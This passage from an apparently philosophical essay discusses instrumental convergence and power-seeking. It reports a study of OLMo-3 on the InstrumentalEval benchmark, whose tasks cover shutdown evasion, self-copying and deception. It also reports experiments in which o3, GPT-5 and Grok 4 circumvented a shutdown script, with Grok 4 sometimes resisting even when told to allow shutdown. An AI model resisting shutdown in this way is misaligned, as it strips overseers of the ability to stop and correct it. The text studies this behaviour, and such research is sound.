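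Tarsney's results concern an agent's choices directly, so they don't require a definition of promotion. This is a good reply for convergence in general, but it doesn't restore the claim about extreme amounts of resources. One must still show that acquiring those resources improves the agent's options enough to outweigh what it gives up, and the neighbour needed to know the same thing about the developer's loan.

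Sharadin notes that philosophers had used similar arguments long before Bostrom, and usually reached more cheerful conclusions. On a common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that people with limited abilities will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. An agent that could do everything alone would not have this reason. The same style of argument can therefore predict either cooperation or conquest, depending on how capable the agent is.

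### Wanting resources and getting them

To predict that an agent will get resources, a forecaster has to know whether it can get them and whether any are available, besides knowing that it will seek them. Suppose an agent will get a particular computing centre only if it tries to, and the forecaster is 90 percent sure that it will try. If the centre is for sale and the agent would succeed 95 percent of the time, the forecast is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. If nine equally capable rivals will also compete for the centre and only one can have it, the forecast is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent.

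Convergence itself makes such rivals more likely, because agents with very different goals may all want the same resource, such as computing power. As the case that every agent will seek a scarce resource gets stronger, a forecaster can be less confident that any particular agent will get it, unless that agent is much more capable than the rest.

The forecaster may also need to know how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed, since an agent that expects to fail may not try. A strong agent may never try to take power because it underestimates itself, and a weak one may try and lose because it overestimates its chances.

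### What models write about seeking power

Researchers have begun to test whether current AI systems show the tendencies that Omohundro and Bostrom described. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of one open language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, using copies its developers had released from successive stages of training.

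The model had first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker rewarded it for correct results in areas such as mathematics and programming. If rewarding a model for achieving results encourages it to seek power, one might expect that tendency to grow during this stage.

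The tasks came from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of situations in which a model might evade shutdown, hack computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to share people's aims, or deceive them. In one task, the model helps to organise a climate conference and has to explain how it would handle some influential sceptics who plan to attend. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence, and the researchers counted answers that scored at least 0.5.

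| Stage of training | Answers showing signs of instrumental convergence |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning preferences | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in training and then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the imitation stage and the final version, 13 tasks stopped showing such signs and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, though the researchers tested that model only at the start and end points.

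The fall is better established than the height of the peak. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on 88 percent of answers from the final version, but on only 55 percent at step 200. With 76 tasks, each changed verdict moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so a version that reasoned at greater length might have run out of room before it described a plan. That would lower its score for a reason unrelated to its goals.

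The results count against the expectation that more reward training steadily makes a model write more about evading shutdown or deceiving people. They are much weaker evidence about the convergence thesis, which concerns capable agents that choose actions for their consequences. A model gains no resources by describing how it would run an imaginary conference. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that checking a mathematical answer gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself.

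A low score could mean that the final version lost a tendency to seek power, never had one, or became less likely to write about it. A capable agent that wanted power might also have good reason to give harmless answers in a test. A high score is just as hard to interpret, since a model can describe a deceptive plan without having a goal that the plan would serve. Scored text is most useful for forecasting what the same model will write in reply to similar questions.

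### What models do when someone switches them off

Actions are better evidence than descriptions of actions. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script and kept solving problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

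This looks like the chess robot resisting its off switch, but the models had instructions to finish a task and no reason to think that stopping mattered more. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

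Thorstad adds that none of the models was about to cause serious harm, so the experiment can't show whether they would resist if they were. It does show that a forecaster who knows that survival is useful for most goals may still not know how often a given model will resist a given request. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would erase them and replace them with a more capable system, although an agent trying to survive would have more reason to resist.
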